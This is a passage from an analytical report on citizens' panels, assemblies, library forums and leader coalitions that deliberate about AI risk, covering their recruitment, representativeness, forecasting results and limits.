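Dalton reported in February, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, that Mayor Alfred Vellucci tried to ban the research completely. When that failed, he and the other eight councillors unanimously approved the board's proposals. The resulting rules went further than the federal ones. According to the National Library of Medicine, the committees overseeing the research had to include representatives of laboratory technicians, and workers had to have safety training. Technicians handle the material all day, so they closely resemble Wynne's farmers.

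The board decided against George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard and a prominent opponent of the research, but he still said it had "exercised sober judgement". His praise is better evidence of a fair process than praise from the winning side would be. Dahl (1977) reported in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* that in December 1977 three former members were advising the permanent committee that monitored the laboratories, so the city evidently valued their experience too.

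The feared epidemics never came, federal officials relaxed their guidelines from 1978, and Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry. A total ban would have been a costly mistake, so the board was right to reject one. Its extra safeguards are harder to judge, because the research would probably have turned out safe without them. The board considered only health hazards and said that the wider ethical questions were outside its task.

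The case shows that lay people can write workable rules for a technical hazard. But they had 100 hours, and they could adjust a ready-made scale of containment from the federal guidelines. A forum on AI agents would have much less settled standards to work from, and a library session lasts 90 minutes.

### Two panels on AI

The People's Panel on AI met in London in November 2023, alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit. Connected by Data, a non-profit that campaigns for a public say over data and AI, organised it in six weeks. Eleven members, chosen by lottery from across England, spent four days questioning experts and attending the AI Fringe, a programme of public events around the summit. They then presented seven recommendations to an audience of specialists. The first recommendation listed in Davies (2023), *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, was a global governing body in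 which citizens and impartial experts would sit with governments, including those of poorer countries. The panel also wanted help for workers through training and taxes.

Connected by Data overstates the results when it says they "prove" that the public can understand AI quickly and cheaply. Eleven people are too few for a survey of their answers to show much, and the published accounts come from members, organisers and guests at the final session, who had reasons to be pleased. Their remarks are still useful evidence of what the members contributed. One guest was humbled by how far specialists get lost in detail, when the panel wanted to know what AI would do to schools, their jobs and a disabled neighbour. Janet, a panel member, recalled a speaker suggesting that ordinary citizens couldn't understand the technology, but she thought the panel could ask what its value was and whether society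 wanted it. These are contributions of the first three kinds, and nobody in the room seems to have needed the members to make forecasts.

The Belgian panel of 2024 was larger and longer, and its organisers measured opinions. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) describes, in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, how the government invited citizens to advise on AI during its six months in that role. Sixty people met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April, and only three dropped out. They first saw demonstrations of 15 existing uses of AI, in areas such as health, defence and job placement, and then chose their own themes. Speakers answered members' questions. In the last weekend, experts criticised the draft and the members voted on nine key messages.

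Members filled in the same questionnaire at the start and the end, scoring each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Statement | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Citizens chosen by lottery can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

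The organisers describe the change in trust as a rise of 26 per cent, although 3.8 is 46 per cent more than 2.6. They had no comparison group, so some of the movement may have come from the news or from people answering the same questions twice. The questionnaire also asked only about attitudes. It can't show whether members knew more about AI at the end, and the organisers had deliberately left out how the technology works, because they thought members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". (The "AI test" in the report was a trial of software that transcribed and summarised the discussions.)

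The organisers call the shift in attitudes positive. This is close to the deficit model, because calling it positive treats more trust in AI as a good result of learning. More trust is good only if AI deserves it, and a panel that learned about a dangerous product ought to end up trusting it less.

The members' writing is better evidence of their ability than the scores are, because it shows them weighing values well, stating the trade-offs and recording objections. On the environment, they asked whether the polluter should pay for the energy that AI uses, and concluded that an application's value to society mattered more. They would accept environmental costs for health care but penalise useless applications. One member objected that such a charge would fall mainly on research and that it was unclear whether the user or the developer was the polluter. Another asked why AI should pay for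 its energy use when other communication programmes don't. On medicine, the members agreed that a human should make the final decision, but some thought that AI could correct the bias of doctors who work with particular drug companies.

Members also questioned a judgement that experts and legislators had already made. They were surprised that the EU's new AI Act treated deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) as a low risk, and they wanted them classed as high. A press release published by Press Club Brussels Europe (2024) acknowledged some distance between the Act and citizens' concerns, particularly on deepfakes and the environment. The panel may have been wrong about the law, because a "high-risk" label brings particular duties that may not suit deepfakes, but its point that deepfakes' effect on public trust deserved more weight doesn't depend on the label.

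The members were candid about what they couldn't do. In their message on taxes, monopolies and the economy, they noted that they had not reached a fully developed vision and suggested a separate panel on the subject. One member abstained on another message because he had been able to take so little part in the debate.

Davies (2024), in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, noticed that many of the Belgian panel's messages resembled those of the People's Panel. The panels may have converged because the concerns are widely shared, or because they heard much the same things, since both sets of organisers focused on AI that people already meet in daily life.

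### Forecasting and the persuasion tournament

Human extinction and a lasting loss of human control have never happened, so a forum can't use past rates to estimate how likely they are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tried to find out whether experts and skilled generalists would agree on the likelihood if they argued for long enough.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events over a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute had participants forecast first alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning.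 Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI (AI experts only, in the first column) | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups differed most on AI. The organisers reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had not materially moved either side. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody would find out for decades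 who was right. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Some participants blamed the format for how little views changed. They had argued in written comment threads with about a dozen people, most of them anonymous, and one remembered waiting over a week for replies. Another kept wanting to set up calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts may not have been typical of their fields, since 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup. People in a citizens' assembly, who talk face to face with a facilitator present, might have changed their views more. But views also changed little in a smaller follow-up, in which worried and sceptical participants looked together for the near-term events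 that would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow that gap by about one percentage point.

The tournament's short-range questions have begun to produce results, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of its 172 questions. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

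Across all subjects the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because both were too hopeful about clean-energy technology. Neither group beat a simple rule that nothing would change, though the median of everyone's forecasts did somewhat better than individuals, as expected from averaging. The scores don't settle the argument about extinction, because people who did well on the short-range questions gave no higher or lower estimates of long-range risk than people who did badly. The experts' better results on AI count in their favour, but the four AI questions are close to a single observation, because anyone who expected slow progress would have got all four wrong.

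Superforecasters got their places by predicting well, so we can infer little from their results about a panel chosen by lottery. Educated members of the public were far less accurate in the tournament, scoring about as well as the bottom 3 per cent of participants would have. Their estimates of extinction risk also fell about a millionfold when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages, so those estimates can't have been carefully considered.

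Later surveys had similar results. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed several hundred experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public about AI. In *Introducing LEAP*, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of comparisons. In spring 2026 the institute asked when AI would be able to complete, with an 80 per cent success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters who doubted AI most in 2022, or at least superforecasters as a group, seem to have become less sceptical after watching the technology improve. Over nine months, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's importance by 0.39 on a ten-point scale, while the public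 raised its estimate by 0.07.

Forecasts of harm showed a similar gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent, and the public 35 per cent. Yet the public was less hopeful about AI's overall effect on the United States, with 42 per cent expecting it to be positive, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts.

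The survey respondents did not have the days of learning that a mini-public gets. A forum would probably close some of the gap, because part of it must come from people not knowing what AI can already do. None of this suggests that twelve people at a local forum should produce their own estimate of extinction risk.

### Whether panels only follow their experts

Sceptics of lay panels say that members adopt the opinions of whichever experts they meet, focus on harms they already know about, and can't assess technical claims. If all this is true, a panel on AI risk adds little except the appearance of democracy, because whoever chose the speakers has already determined the decision.

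The Belgian figures give the first complaint some support. Trust rose sharply after the members met a line-up with many people who build or promote AI. The report lists 35 speakers and experts consulted in preparation, mostly from universities, hospitals, public bodies and companies, including Microsoft, and none from a trade union or campaign group. Members also repeated a figure they could not have checked, that one online video with 14 billion views had used as much energy as all the households of Ghent use in a year. Published estimates of streaming's energy use have differed by more than a factor of ten.

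But the same members asked for stricter treatment of deepfakes than the law required and warned of lost pay, unemployment and excessive corporate power, so they had not simply absorbed their speakers' outlook. The Cambridge board heard fierce advocates on both sides and sided fully with neither. It is reasonable for members to follow experts who are right, but they may hear only one side, depending on who chooses the experts. Testing how much the choice of speakers matters would mean giving similar panels different speakers and comparing their conclusions, but neither the British nor the Belgian organisers had a second panel.

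The sceptics are right that the panels focused on familiar harms. The Belgian members' sub-themes included work, health, climate, education and defence, and none was about AI escaping human control. The closest was a demand that humans remain responsible for decisions in war. But the Belgian members had started from 15 demonstrations of existing products, and the organisers of the AI Fringe wanted to talk more about current effects on society than about existential harms. The panels had little occasion to consider loss of control, so their discussions aren't evidence that lay people would neglect it. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, few AI researchers put existential risk first either.

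The hardest objection to answer is that people without expertise can't judge technical claims. A panel can't settle whether a test would detect a deceptive AI system, but it can find out whether specialists disagree about the test, who paid for it, and what would happen if it failed. The Cambridge members didn't need expertise in biology to see that the safeguards were worth having if the optimists were wrong. This kind of judgement is more useful when experts disagree. Some informed people put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 3 per cent and others at 0.38 per cent, and months of argument didn't bring them together, so a panel has no agreed technical answer to contradict.

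People without expertise can contribute their values, and they can question assumptions if they have enough time. They can contribute occupational knowledge only if the panel includes people from the relevant occupations. They can't contribute useful forecasts, at least without training or practice in forecasting. There is no evidence yet from panels on how well lay people judge loss of control, because it was not the question put to the British and Belgian panels.

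To find out what people without expertise can contribute, an organiser could separate forecasting from the question of how companies should act. Members would hear the range of expert estimates and the strongest argument for each end, then say what they would require of a company if the risk were 3 per cent and if it were 0.38 per cent. Someone who can't judge which figure is more accurate may still think that either is too high for a company to accept on everyone's behalf, or that the possible cures for disease justify the risk.

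## How members are found: lottery, open invitation and civic groups

Organisers usually find a forum's members by lottery, by open invitation or through an existing group, though some invite the leaders of organisations instead. Every method leaves some people out, and organisers who don't know whom can easily assume that a well-attended forum represents the public.

### Representativeness, inclusion and diversity

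A group is representative of a population if its make-up matches the population's on stated traits. For example, if the group is matched on age and 30 per cent of a town's adults are over 60, about 30 per cent of the members are too. The traits have to be stated because a panel can match the town on age and sex but differ greatly from it in trust in technology. Inclusion means that people affected by a decision and people who usually stay away from meetings attend and can take a full part. Diversity is the range of differences among members, whatever the proportions.

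Suppose a hospital wants to replace its sign-language interpreters with an AI system, and the town convenes a jury of 40 by a perfect lottery. If 2 per cent of residents are deaf, the chance that the jury has no deaf member is 0.98^40, or about 45 per cent. Such a jury would represent the town fairly, and its members would probably differ a good deal in age, work and opinion, but none of them would ever have to use the system. Reserving ten seats for deaf residents and hiring interpreters for the meetings would make the jury more inclusive but less representative. A panel can also be very diverse without being representative, as a panel of one bishop, one anarchist, one billionaire and one asylum seeker would be.

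### A lottery in two stages

The French-speaking Swiss assembly of November 2025 is a good example of a lottery with quotas because its organisers published figures for each stage. The AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran it with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the selection.

1. The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random from French-speaking Switzerland, with a balance of the sexes and of age groups from 16 upwards.
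2. The organisers wrote to all 7,000 people, asking them to fill in a questionnaire about AI and to say whether they would attend four days of meetings. Of these, 734 filled it in, and 177 of them said they were willing and available.
3. The organisers sorted the volunteers by age, sex, education and political position, and set a target for each category using population statistics and the responses they had.
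4. They gave each volunteer a probability of selection, higher for people in categories that were short of volunteers, and then drew names at random.
5. When somebody declined or could not come, they drew a replacement from the remaining volunteers in the same way, until they had 40 members.

The first draw decides who gets a letter, and the weighted second draw makes up for differences in who volunteers. For example, about 87 of the 177 volunteers had a university-level education, and 15 of them became members, so a graduate's chance of selection was about 17 per cent. The other 90 volunteers filled 25 places, so their chance was about 28 per cent.

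| | 734 respondents | 177 volunteers | 40 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Left (0 to 3 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Centre (4 to 7) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Right (8 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

People on the right were less willing to give up four days, and the draw only partly made up for this. But the numbers are small. Three of the 37 members who gave a political position were on the right, and one more would have brought their share close to that among respondents. Forty people are also too few to match a region on every trait at once. Eight came from Jura, the least populous French-speaking canton. Nobody under 18 took part, although the letters had gone to people aged 16 and over. Very few members were unemployed, most lived in households with enough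 money, and many voted regularly.

A much larger loss came earlier, when nine in ten of those who got a letter did not answer the questionnaire, so their views are unknown. The EPFL AI Center suggests that short deadlines were partly to blame, and that the technical subject may have put off people who felt they knew little about AI. If so, the lottery lost many of the people who are usually missing from the discussion, and including them is a main reason for holding such a forum.

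The 40 members met over two weekends. They heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, the centre's co-director, talked with two members of the national parliament, questioned experts, and reduced eight clusters of issues to five. Their 20 proposals included a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work and a task force against cybercrime. They also wanted limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. In the survey, 63 per cent of respondents had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but no proposal dealt specifically with that danger.

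Members rated the facilitators' neutrality at 10.1 out of 11, and on average they left with a more favourable view of AI. Like the Belgian panel, the assembly had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of that change it caused. In the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, Salathé suggests extending the process to all of Switzerland.

### What quotas cannot correct

Quotas correct only for traits that organisers measure, and the trait most likely to distort a forum on AI is how much people care about AI.

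Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people at random. Of these, 2,000 are keen on AI and accept at a rate of 9 per cent, while the other 8,000 accept at 1.5 per cent. That gives 180 keen volunteers and 120 others, so keen people make up 20 per cent of those invited but 60 per cent of the 300 volunteers. A plain random draw of 40 volunteers would produce about 24 keen members, when a true cross-section would have eight. These rates are invented, but the overall acceptance rate of 3 per cent is close to the 2.5 per cent in Switzerland.

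If keen people are equally common among men and women, young and old, quotas on age and sex don't change the share of members who are keen, because 60 per cent of the volunteers in every category are keen. Quotas help little even when age strongly predicts keenness. Suppose that half of the people invited are under 45, and that 30 per cent of the younger half are keen, compared with 10 per cent of the older half.

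| | Under 45 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Keen people among them | 1,500 | 500 |
| Keen volunteers (9%) | 135 | 45 |
| Other volunteers (1.5%) | 52.5 | 67.5 |
| Keen share of volunteers | 72% | 40% |

An age quota would give the younger and older halves of the town 20 of the 40 places each. About 14 of the younger members and 8 of the older ones would be keen, which makes 22 instead of the 24 without a quota. The group would match the town's age mix, but more than half of its members would still be keen.

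The calculation is the same if "keen" is replaced with "frightened". Either way, a group that starts out so lopsided is more likely to polarise, and its members' errors will be more alike, so adding members does less to cancel them out.

Organisers can remedy this directly with a quota on attitudes to AI. They can ask people how they feel about AI in the first stage, then give eight places to keen volunteers and 32 to the rest. The Swiss organisers had the information to do this, because they had asked all 734 respondents how they felt about AI's effect on society. Of these, 37 per cent were positive, 30 per cent neutral and 31 per cent negative. But their quotas covered education and political position, not attitudes to AI, and their report does not compare the volunteers' attitudes with everyone else's. Publishing that comparison would take very little effort and would be more informative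 to readers than the balance of men and women.

An attitude quota has limits because volunteers may give the answer they think will get them chosen. The 120 volunteers who aren't keen are also unusual, because they have agreed to spend several days on a subject that doesn't excite them.

Organisers can also try to raise the acceptance rate by paying members, offering childcare, or telephoning people who haven't replied. If the other 8,000 accepted at 3 per cent instead of 1.5, the pool would include 240 of them and the keen share would fall from 60 to 43 per cent, a far bigger improvement than the age quota made.

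### Open invitations: libraries and cafés

An open event has the same self-selection but no second draw to correct any of it. The organiser usually doesn't know who saw the notice, so can't work out how unusual the audience is. But a meeting costs little and can happen in any town with a free room.

The AI Safety Awareness Project, the non-profit behind the library session in Hawaii, runs the largest of the American programmes described here. In *AI Safety & Libraries*, its training slides for librarians, it reports having run more than 50 workshops for over 1,000 library patrons, or about 20 per workshop. Its stated mission is that everyone should have a voice in the direction of AI. It places itself on a "middle ground" between people who want nothing to do with AI and people who want it deregulated and accelerated. The slides cover energy use, bias, surveillance, misinformation and concentrated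 power before turning to loss of control.

In October 2026 the AI Safety Awareness Project offered libraries ready-made discussions at three levels. Staff choose those that suit their community, and can use a facilitation guide and sign up for office hours. The project tells librarians that they don't need to know all the answers about AI, only their community. This is sensible, because many branches have someone who is good at running a discussion but few have an AI expert on staff.

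The titles probably affect who comes, though. "Why Are We Sprinting Off The AI Cliff?" and "The AI Takeover: Who Controls our Future?" will attract people who already worry about AI. "AI & Data Centers: What Are They Building?" and "Child Safety & AI" may draw people who have never thought about AI risk in general, such as neighbours of a building site and parents. A library could test this for free by advertising the same discussion under two titles in two branches and asking people at the door how worried they are about AI.

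The programme has yet to show a measured effect. The project collects responses through a workshop survey and a feedback form, but the results it gives are attendance figures. A thousand patrons is a modest reach, and attendance figures do not show whether people left better able to judge anything or how many arrived already convinced.

Supporters also say that libraries can bring a broader range of people into discussions about AI. WebJunction's *Intentional AI conversations at your library* (2026), a notice for a training webinar, describes a nationwide coalition of libraries, library associations and AI safety education groups, formed because conversations about AI have rarely included the people AI affects most. Libraries have an advantage here, because people who visit to borrow novels or print forms may come across a discussion they would never have looked for. But nobody will know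 whether the audience is any broader until libraries record who comes.

Many library programmes on AI aren't forums. Route Fifty's *How libraries can help the public engage with AI* describes a learning centre in San Jose, California, and classes in Frisco, Texas, where visitors build simple chatbots. These are useful, but they teach people to use AI without asking them to judge it.

Cafés are even more informal. In 2024, the French government's advisory council on digital affairs launched Café IA, a programme of local meetings about AI that associations, libraries and others can host. Universities run similar events. At Auburn University in Alabama, academics from engineering, journalism, history and art hold AI Cafés with members of the community, according to the university's *AI for good*. They want to change how people talk about AI by drawing on the arts and humanities as well as the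 sciences. They explained the idea to engineers in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, according to the university's *What Happens When You Host an AI Café*.

Some AI cafés serve a narrower group. Maastricht University's *AI Café* describes a student-led group in the Netherlands that offers students a judgement-free space to speak honestly about how they use AI. The group's planned topics include academic integrity and how to evaluate what AI produces. Such a café may help its members a great deal, but it can do little to widen the discussion of AI risk because they are all students at one university.

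### Civic groups

A civic group has things that a lottery can't supply, such as a hall, a mailing list, a regular meeting night and members who trust one another. Leana's comparison of classmates with strangers showed that trust helps discussion more than popular accounts of groupthink suggest. Members of a congregation will also meet again next week, so unlike strangers at a one-off event, they can come back to a question after thinking about it.

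Civic groups have another advantage that organisers tend to overlook, because people join a choir or a service club for reasons unrelated to AI. If a club devotes one of its ordinary meetings to AI, most of those present will have come out of habit. Suppose 20 per cent of the club's members are keen on AI, as in the town, and 30 people turn up as usual. About six of them will be keen, whereas 60 per cent of the lottery pool was keen. The club may therefore match the town's interest in AI more closely than a carefully balanced panel does, and interest is the trait that most distorts a forum on AI. The club loses this advantage if it advertises a special evening on AI, because then mainly the interested members will come.

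On most other traits the club will be less like the town, since it leaves out everyone who wouldn't join it. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam distinguished two kinds of social tie. Bonding ties connect people who are alike, as in an ethnic mutual-aid society or a close-knit congregation, and give them support and loyalty. Bridging ties connect people across social divisions, as in an ecumenical council or a sports club that draws on the whole town, and bring them information that their own circle doesn't have.

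Most groups are alike in some ways and varied in others. A parish may include a surgeon and a cleaner who share a creed, and a trade union may include believers and atheists who share an employer. For a forum, it matters whether members differ on the things that bear on its question. A parish whose members have varied jobs would be well placed to discuss AI at work, but less well placed to discuss whether an AI system could ever deserve moral concern, because their shared creed would probably steer most of them the same way.

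Pairing groups is one way to get both trust and variety. The public library in Schaumburg Township, Illinois, worked with the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to teach residents how AI affects politics. The library has a building and visitors who come for other reasons, and the League has members who care about elections. A congregation and a union branch could pair up in the same way over several evenings, with half of each small group coming from the congregation and half from the union.

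Alliances across political lines can be hard to sustain. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that in March 2026 a group called Humans First gathered close to 75 New Yorkers in an auditorium, from conservative supporters of President Trump to progressive environmentalists. They shared worries about the wealth and power behind AI. Exactly a month later, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, Humans First announced that it was becoming an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" for an "America First AI policy". Opposition to the same companies brought people together for an evening, but longer-lasting alliances probably need ties that members value for some other reason.

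### Meetings of leaders

The most ambitious attempts to cross these divisions bring together leaders instead of members. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, held a conference in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 political, community and thought leaders attended, and that they didn't know who else was coming until they walked in. Staff of conservative think tanks sat beside progressive organisers and religious leaders.

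The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of 33 principles under five headings. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote the text in several workshops and finalised it after meeting in New Orleans to ratify it. Its principles include a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The declaration would also deny AI systems legal personhood, require labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and hold executives criminally liable for some harms. Teachers' and actors' unions, evangelical leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, endorsed it.

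The guests were politically very diverse, but much less diverse in their relation to AI. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) names 100 people, of whom 12 worked for the institute and six for Worldview Studio, whose staff included the event manager. At least 20 others came from organisations devoted mainly to AI safety or AI policy, so roughly a third of the guests were already in the field. Only one person listed a union body as an employer, and one was an assistant pastor.

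Joe Allen, who wrote about technology for Bannon's programme, was surprised by how quickly people agreed. Even the least popular principle won approval from 94 per cent of those present. This is real evidence that people who disagree about nearly everything else can share worries about AI, but it is weaker evidence about the worries themselves, because the institute had chosen the guests. The agenda would also have given a sceptic of AI risk little to do. Richardson's *Keep the Future Human*, an account for an interfaith organisation, reports that Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, opened the meeting by arguing against a "race to replace" humans and asked for a declaration by the end.

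Such endorsements are weak evidence of what the leaders' members think. Teachers elect a union president mainly over pay and conditions, and signing a statement on AI reflects the president's own judgement, or at most an executive committee's. Randi Weingarten, who heads the American Federation of Teachers, helped to draft the text. She told Nguyen that lawmakers would grow nervous if several unions, religious bodies and allies from the other party joined forces. Leaders sign for leverage, which is a good reason, but they would have the same reason if half their members disagreed or had never thought about the issue.

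The signatures are also weaker evidence of support than they appear. Nguyen's article carries a correction because the institute had listed the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, when the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute signed with a note that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work. The public list of organisations includes a sports photography website, an entry that reads only "Self", and several names that appear twice.

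The organisers saw part of this problem. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that a room of civil society groups may think something is representative, but "you have to actually validate those with real people". The institute therefore paid for a survey of 1,004 likely voters in February. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80 per cent preferred a future with humans in charge and strong oversight, while 10 per cent preferred fast development with few rules. Among Trump voters, 73 per cent chose human control. Overall, 69 per cent agreed with the ban on superintelligence and 9 per cent disagreed.

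The survey is good evidence that the principles are not fringe opinions, but its main question made respondents choose between two packages. One combined human control, protected children, strong privacy and accountable companies, and the other left safety mainly to engineers and markets. A respondent who wanted both strong privacy and fast development had no way to say so. The survey also didn't sample teachers, evangelicals or actors separately, so it can't be used to tell what members of the signing organisations think. A union could find out by asking a random sample of its members, or by having some branches discuss the principles and vote on each one separately.

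The principles had less support among voters than at the New Orleans conference. The least popular principle in the survey, on monopolies and shared benefits, got 69 per cent, while every principle got at least 94 per cent at the conference. The wording and setting differed, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the invited leaders were evidently more united than the people they hoped to speak for.

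People who agreed on principles also disagreed widely about policy. On 15 September 2026 the institute held an all-day "Pro-Human Assembly" in a Washington ballroom for nearly 300 people. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists members of Congress from both parties, union presidents and a Nobel laureate in economics as scheduled speakers. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), Bannon spoke directly after the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, and both attacked the AI industry.

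Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a treaty with China to pause advanced development. Bannon wanted to stop the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to send Chinese nationals home from American laboratories. A negotiator couldn't easily achieve both aims. Despite its name, the event was closer to a rally than a citizens' assembly, since speakers addressed an audience and nobody had to work out a common position. If Sanders and Bannon had spent a weekend with a facilitator and a draft treaty, they would have had to find out whether they agreed on anything beyond distrust of the industry.

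The University of Edinburgh tried a more deliberative version on 26 March 2026, when it brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, academia, civic society and the wider public for what it called a stakeholder assembly. The university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* defines this as a structured dialogue informed by experts. In a citizens' assembly, by contrast, a lottery picks the members and they speak only for themselves. The Edinburgh participants sat at 13 tables and discussed infrastructure, the adoption of AI in public services, and ethics. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Governing the Future* (2026) records unresolved disagreements, including over whether Britain needs its own AI infrastructure and how far AI should go in surgery.

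The stakeholders could explain in detail how health data moves between hospitals and universities, and why staff struggle to act on an algorithm's output. A random sample would rarely include anyone who knew this. But the university wrote the 16 recommendations, "shaped by" the discussions, and some would benefit the university directly. One calls for a standing citizens' assembly with the university as its partner, and another for long-term funding of the national supercomputer that the university hosts. The participants may well have wanted both, but the report doesn't give any votes, so readers can't tell how many did.

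### Leaving out industry

The Future of Life Institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles with the support of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who now lead rival AI companies. In New Orleans in 2026, the institute invited nobody from the industry. Javorsky called this "a very deliberate design choice". At other events on AI's impact on society, she had noticed that corporate interests came to dominate because of their size and funding.

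The rule was not absolute, since the list of names includes the heads of two firms, Servitium AI and the AI safety start-up Conjecture. But it kept out the large developers, so parents who had lost children could speak without a company lawyer present. Participants could also spend the time on what they wanted, without first having to answer claims about what is commercially possible. The history of the Asilomar principles suggests that the institute gave up little commitment by excluding the developers, because company leaders had signed those principles and then raced one another anyway.

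The main loss is knowledge. One principle forbids designing AI systems so that they can "autonomously self-improve". Aguirre had pointed out in his opening talk that some current models can already write and improve their own code. An engineer from one of those companies would have asked at once what counts as a breach, such as whether an AI agent can write training code that a person approves in ten seconds. The people best placed to spot that gap also had a reason to exploit it. Their absence made it easier to agree on the text but left the principle harder to apply.

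Organisers can hear from companies without making them members. The citizen board in Cambridge heard scientists from both sides, but nobody with a stake in the research was a member. A coalition could similarly invite company engineers to answer questions for a morning and then ask them to leave. Excluding companies doesn't remove self-interest, since campaign groups need donors and, as in Edinburgh, universities need grants.

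### Letting affected people meet first

Javorsky's reason for excluding companies is a version of an argument the philosopher Nancy Fraser made in 1990. She argued that subordinated groups need places of their own to work out their interests, because in a supposedly open debate they tend to end up speaking in other people's terms. For a forum, this means the people most affected by a decision should deliberate among themselves before joining a mixed group.

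If a city uses an AI system to flag suspicious benefit claims, a claimant who receives a wrong demand may be embarrassed, thinking she filled in the form badly. If ten such claimants spend an evening together, they may discover that the demands all arrived after a change of address, and that none of them could reach a person by telephone. A jury of 40 would include only one or two of them, alongside accountants and officials, and without that earlier meeting they probably wouldn't mention the demands.

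Sommers seated Black jurors in pairs to guard against this kind of silence. People can also stay quiet because they feel out of their depth. Richardson reports that participants at the New Orleans conference said many religious communities feel unprepared to engage with AI. Holding an evening meeting for members alone, with a good briefing, would let them ask basic questions before they meet with people who discuss AI for a living.

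The obvious objection is group polarisation. If a dozen illustrators who have lost work to image generators meet only with each other, they will hear many new arguments against AI companies and few in the companies' favour. Their views may harden, as those of the like-minded groups in Colorado did, and they may arrive at the mixed meeting with less patience.

Supporters have a partial answer in a 2009 case study by the political scientist Christopher Karpowitz, with Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond, of disadvantaged people who deliberated separately in a civic forum. Participants became better informed and more confident, and considered a range of views instead of polarising. Unlike the Colorado discussions, the forum was organised and included evidence from different sides. One case without a comparison group isn't conclusive, but it fits the research on like-minded partisans that Chwalisz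 cites.

The objection also depends on who is meeting. Claimants pool facts that nobody else has collected, so their views may be firmer at the end because they are better informed. People who already write the memos and run the organisations have less to gain from meeting in private, because they know one another's arguments and the outside world hears from them anyway. On that reasoning, the case for a separate meeting is much stronger for benefit claimants or content moderators than for the leaders in New Orleans or the attendees of the February 2026 summit on existential risk.

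Organisers should therefore follow a separate meeting with a mixed one, whose date is already set. They could ask the claimants to bring a list of what happened to them and the questions they want answered, and to leave their recommendations until the mixed group has met. Facts and questions hold up better than positions in discussion with people who disagree. Organisers should also seat at least two or three of the claimants at each table, so that none has to defend the list alone.

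## Who sets the question and chooses the evidence

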